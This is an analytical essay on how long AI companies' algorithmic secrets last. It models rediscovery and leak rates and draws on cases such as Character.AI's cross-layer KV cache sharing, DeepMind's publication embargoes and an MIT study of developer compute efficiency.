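The observer reports an average wait of about seven months, but the true average is 33 months. Three quarters of the observed cases are easy ideas. The sample includes only the hard ideas that rivals happened to find early, so their average wait appears to be less than a year instead of five years. Watching for ten years would raise the overall estimate only to 1.9 years.

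The Kaplan–Meier method corrects for advances that rivals have yet to match, but it can't correct for techniques that remain secret. It requires a list of the unmatched advances, and those techniques would be missing from it.

### Discoveries that never reach print

Other missing discoveries make multiples look too rare. Suppose rivals would find a certain kind of idea an average of six months after the first group, which always publishes after three. By then a rival has found 39% of the ideas (1 − *e*⁻⁰·⁵). The other 61% look like singletons, although rivals would have found nearly all of them within another two years. If half of the rivals that had found an idea then abandon their papers, only about 20% of the ideas appear as multiples in the published record.

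A rival may also discover a secret technique and keep it secret too. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders write that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew DeepMind's scaling rule before DeepMind published it in March 2022. They give no source for this, though Buck talks regularly to researchers at the leading companies. If the claim is right, three companies knew a rule that appears in the published record as one company's discovery. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, so the three companies may not have discovered the rule independently. But the published record would look the same if DeepMind had been the last company to find the rule rather than the only one.

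Nobody knows which bias is larger, and the answer probably varies with the kind of idea. University groups working on image generation publish within weeks, so abandoned papers are likely the main loss there. Hidden ideas probably matter more for the leading companies' training methods.

### Techniques in private use

Character.AI, which offers conversations with fictional characters, used a technique called cross-layer sharing at about the same time as academics published it. As a model writes, it normally stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache, with a separate set for each layer, and a long conversation can fill a chip's memory. In cross-layer sharing, several layers use the same keys and values, so the model stores fewer sets.

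Brandon, Mishra and colleagues published a version on 21 May 2024 in *Reducing Transformer Key-Value Cache Size with Cross-Layer Attention*. They trained billion-parameter models and compared the memory each needed per token. Ordinary attention took 163,840 bytes. Multi-query attention, a 2019 method in which all the queries in a layer share one set of keys and values, took 10,240. Also sharing them between pairs of layers halved this to 5,120, while perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 13.54 to 13.60.

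Park (2024), in *Character.AI*, reproduces a technical post that the company published 30 days after Brandon's paper. The post describes cross-layer sharing as part of the company's production model, where the technique made the cache two to three times smaller. The company was answering more than 20,000 queries a second, and the average message had a history of 180 earlier ones. The post mentions Brandon's paper as a recent publication with a similar result.

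Character.AI could hardly have designed, trained and launched such a model in 30 days, so it probably had the idea before Brandon's paper came out. But its post gives no start date, and a quick change may have been possible, since Zuhri, Adilazuarda and colleagues, in *MLKV*, added their own version of the technique to small existing models by training them further. Character.AI reported that its serving costs had fallen 33-fold since late 2022. The company could have had cross-layer sharing to itself for anywhere from a few weeks to about a year and a half, depending on how early in that period it adopted the technique.

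Character.AI would have gained little from further secrecy, because Haoyi Wu and Kewei Tu had posted a related design on 17 May and Zuhri's group posted another in June. By 2025 there were enough variants for *A Systematic Study of Cross-Layer KV Sharing for Efficient LLM Inference* (Wu, Wu and Tu, 2025) to compare them.

A lab could know the technique without having it in a product. Rajput, Sheng and colleagues built and tested a design closely related to Character.AI's, and posted their results in *Inference-Friendly Models With MixAttention* (2024) about three months after the company's disclosure. Google's Gemma 4 also shares keys and values across layers (Raschka, *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures*). But researchers at Apple still call such sharing a practical challenge (Filippova, Grangier and colleagues, *Stochastic KV Routing*).

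The table lists this case with three others in which a company seems to have used or known a technique before anyone else published it.

| Technique | Company | Evidence that it had the technique | Another group's publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | OpenAI | It sold access to such a model from January 2021 | April 2021 |
| DeepMind's scaling rule | OpenAI and Anthropic | A statement without a source | March 2022 |
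| Cross-layer sharing | Character.AI | Its production model used it by June 2024 | May 2024 |
| Reinforcement learning on long chains of thought | OpenAI | Press reports from November 2023, then o1 | January 2025 |

These cases are a biased sample too. Outsiders know about them because a company disclosed its technique or a rival published it, so the table can't include techniques that are still secret.

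Some secrets are about what doesn't work. Buck and Anders think that OpenAI's staff knew well before outsiders that more reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps would not by itself produce huge gains. A rival that doesn't know this may spend months finding out and then also keep it secret, so such cases never appear in lists of multiple discoveries.

### Embargoes at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Managers could impose a six-month delay on generative AI papers they considered strategic. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that they blocked some papers altogether, including comparisons that made Google's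 Gemini models look bad. DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed, but said it still shared a lot of research.

One researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now" (quoted by Márquez, in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*).

An embargo makes publication dates less reliable as evidence. If a rival publishes the same idea in the fourth month of a six-month embargo, DeepMind will seem two months behind, although its paper was ready four months before the rival published. The delay also gives rivals more time to find the idea. If they take six months on average, there is a 63% chance that one of them will find it before the embargo ends. Some ideas that would have been singletons will then look like multiples.

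Google's later results don't show whether the embargo helped it. Gemini 3 outperformed its rivals in late 2025, but by August 2026 Google's models had fallen behind the best American ones, according to Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026). The embargo was public knowledge before both changes, and many other things affect a model's quality.

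### A model of lead time

Secrecy adds to a company's lead only the time until a rival finds or learns of the idea. To estimate that time, let *r* be the rate at which rivals together rediscover an idea, and *m* the rate at which leaks give it to them, both per year. If both kinds of event happen at random and at constant rates, the average time until some rival has the idea is

1/(*r* + *m*).

Once a rival has the technique, it needs time *b* to build something with it. Bostrom (2016) points out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that *b* gives a discoverer a brief monopoly even if it publishes at once. Perfect security reduces the rate of leaks, *m*, to zero but does not change the rate of independent rediscovery, *r*. If both rates are 2 a year, perfect security lengthens the average wait before a rival has the technique from three months to six.

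Security matters far more for ideas that rivals are unlikely to find:

| Rediscoveries per year, *r* | Average wait with 2 leaks per year | Average wait with no leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 months | 1.5 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 6 months |
| 0.2 | 5.5 months | 60 months |

The last two rows are the easy and hard ideas from the earlier example. With two leaks a year, the average wait over both kinds is 4.2 months, and an observer using the biased figure of 0.58 years for rediscovery would estimate 3.2 months. With no leaks, the true average is 33 months and the estimate is seven months. Selection bias therefore matters little when companies leak constantly, but it could badly mislead a company deciding whether to pay for better security. Even without leaks, the true average is a poor guide to how long any single secret would last, since rivals would find half of these ideas within eleven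 months.

The model depends on several assumptions:

- The rates stay constant. In practice *r* tends to rise as chips improve and related work appears, or fall if people lose interest.
- One leak gives a rival the whole idea. A rumour may give it only a hint.
- Security doesn't affect *r*. But rivals who can't see what the leader is doing may work on something else, as scientists did during the First World War.
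- The building time *b* is the same however the rival gets the idea. A stolen program would shorten it, and so would experiments that the rival had already run while searching.
- Security doesn't create new leaks. ITdaily reports that the publishing rules were a direct reason for some researchers to leave DeepMind, and people who leave take what they know with them. A rival can also buy this channel openly. Google licensed Character.AI's research and hired 32 of its researchers, including the whole pre-training team, according to ZenML.

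The announcement effect raises *r*, the rate at which rivals rediscover an idea. Suppose *r* is 0.5 a year while rivals know nothing of the idea and 4 a year once they learn that it works. If nothing leaks, rivals take an average of two years to rediscover the idea when the company stays silent, and three months when it announces on the first day that the idea works. If it announces after a year, the average is about eleven months, because a rival may find the idea before the announcement. A company that sells a product immediately and hides only the method therefore gives up most of the benefit of secrecy.

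Companies also hide many ideas at once. A single rival that searches for five ideas at the same time, and finds each at a rate of 2 a year, needs six months on average to find any given one but nearly 14 months to find all five. Bostrom uses a similar calculation to argue that secrecy favours large groups. If a small group has a 50% chance of finding each of five necessary ideas in a given time, it has a 3% chance of finding them all. A group with three times as many researchers has an 88% chance for each idea and a 51% chance for all five, so it is 16 times as likely to succeed. If everyone publishes and only the last idea is missing, the large group is at most three times as likely to find it.

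### How much better are some developers?

If companies hold valuable secrets, they should get more out of the same amount of compute than others do. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for this at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. They then fitted

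ln[*y*/(1 − *y*)] = constant + 0.79 log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder,

where *y* is the score, adjusted for guessing. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. The period term is the same for every model released at about that time, so it measures shared progress. The developer term measures a company's lasting advantage over small developers, and the remainder belongs to the individual model.

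Multiplying compute by ten adds 0.79 to the log-odds, so a developer term of 0.79 has the same effect as that increase. Microsoft's term is 1.41, equivalent to multiplying compute by about 60. Nvidia has the highest factor, about 61, and DeepSeek's is 2.3. Shared progress over the whole period was equivalent to multiplying compute by 7.5.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 14 to 18% of the differences between models to the developer, and up to 34% in some samples. For the best models, they attribute 80 to 90% of performance to compute. Between Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the score rose from 30% to 85%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. A nearly 5,000-fold increase in compute contributed 2.9 and shared progress 0.7. OpenAI's advantage over Meta contributed 0.3, only about as much as doubling the compute would. The remainder, specific to the individual models, was −1.3.

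The evidence is weak for the companies with the most to hide. OpenAI's developer term is 0.81 with a standard error of 0.69, so its compute could be worth anywhere from about a fifth of a small developer's to more than 500 times as much. Anthropic's and xAI's terms are almost as uncertain. The compute figures for the large closed models are also outsiders' estimates. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the assumed amount, 0.79 of the gain credited to compute would move to the remainder. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without these estimates and still found that compute was the main source of gains at the frontier, but that version leaves out the large closed models, where secrets matter most.

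A developer's advantage doesn't necessarily come from secrets. It can also reflect better data, more skilled engineers and the use of larger models as teachers. For example, Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the smallest model from a major developer to pass a score of 15%, by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining what was left, and it published the method. The compute assigned to Minitron seems to cover only the retraining, so some of Nvidia's apparent efficiency probably comes from compute it had already used on the larger model.

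The companies don't consistently repeat their own best results. Among models from the same developer, after allowing for release date, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. The gap could reflect secrets that a company used in only some of its models, but it could also reflect specialisation, luck or poor choices.

The analysis is best at detecting advantages that last for years, and most algorithmic secrets probably don't last that long. Suppose a company has a technique equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, but keeps it secret for only six of the 30 months. Once rivals have the technique, it counts as shared progress, so the company's average advantage is only 1.6 times (10⁰·²) if its models are spread evenly over the period. The analysis also excludes ten reasoning models, including o1, which leaves out the best-known secret of the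 period. Character.AI's cache sharing would not show up either, because it saves memory when the model answers, not compute in training.

### What people say secrets are worth

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that companies were already developing the key methods for artificial general intelligence, such as new uses of reinforcement learning and synthetic data. He predicted that within a few years these methods would matter more than a computing cluster 10 or 100 times larger (Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*). Dario Amodei made a similar claim in 2025 when he called for government help against Chinese spies, saying that many such methods are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" (Mezha.Media's *Anthropic asks the US government to protect American AI companies*).

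The MIT study found differences of that size among small models, but nothing close to a hundredfold advantage at the frontier. This doesn't refute Aschenbrenner, who was writing about future methods of a kind the study leaves out. His prediction that reinforcement learning would matter has held up well, but o1 also showed that rivals could match such a breakthrough within months of its announcement. A technique can be worth a tenfold increase in compute and still not stay secret for long, and one that fits in a few lines is especially easy to leak.

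Buck and Anders give a much lower value. Buck guesses that joining a leading AI company would help him about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and the median guess among the company staff he asked was similar. He considers algorithms the least important kind of inside knowledge, behind safety practices and the abilities of unreleased models. He points out that open models aren't far behind closed ones. But he concedes that open models' developers probably trained them partly on closed models' outputs, so the developers' methods may be further behind than the models' scores.

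This estimate is more compatible with Aschenbrenner's than it seems. Buck was asking what would help him make AI safer, and a trick that halves the cost of training may be very valuable to a competitor without helping him do that. He also already hears rumours and occasional leaks, so the 2.5 months measure only what he would gain beyond those. In the lead-time model, his post is evidence that *m* is high, but it provides little evidence about how long a well-kept secret would last. He expects the gap to grow if one company gets far enough ahead that it no longer needs to release its models quickly.

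Bostrom is more concerned with whether the leading developer has time to slow down than with how much secrets earn. He thinks openness is mostly beneficial in the short term, and favours openness about safety methods and goals. But if everyone shares algorithms and code, more developers will be close to the front when very advanced AI arrives. In his example, a developer that needs six more months to make a finished system safe may lose its lead by waiting if rivals are close behind.

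The lead-time model roughly estimates how much secrecy would protect such a developer. If rivals lack one idea and rediscover it at a rate of 2 a year, the chance that none has it after six months is 37% with perfect security and 14% if leaks are as frequent as rediscoveries. Rivals would also need time to build the system, which would make the developer's lead more likely to last whether or not it kept the idea secret.
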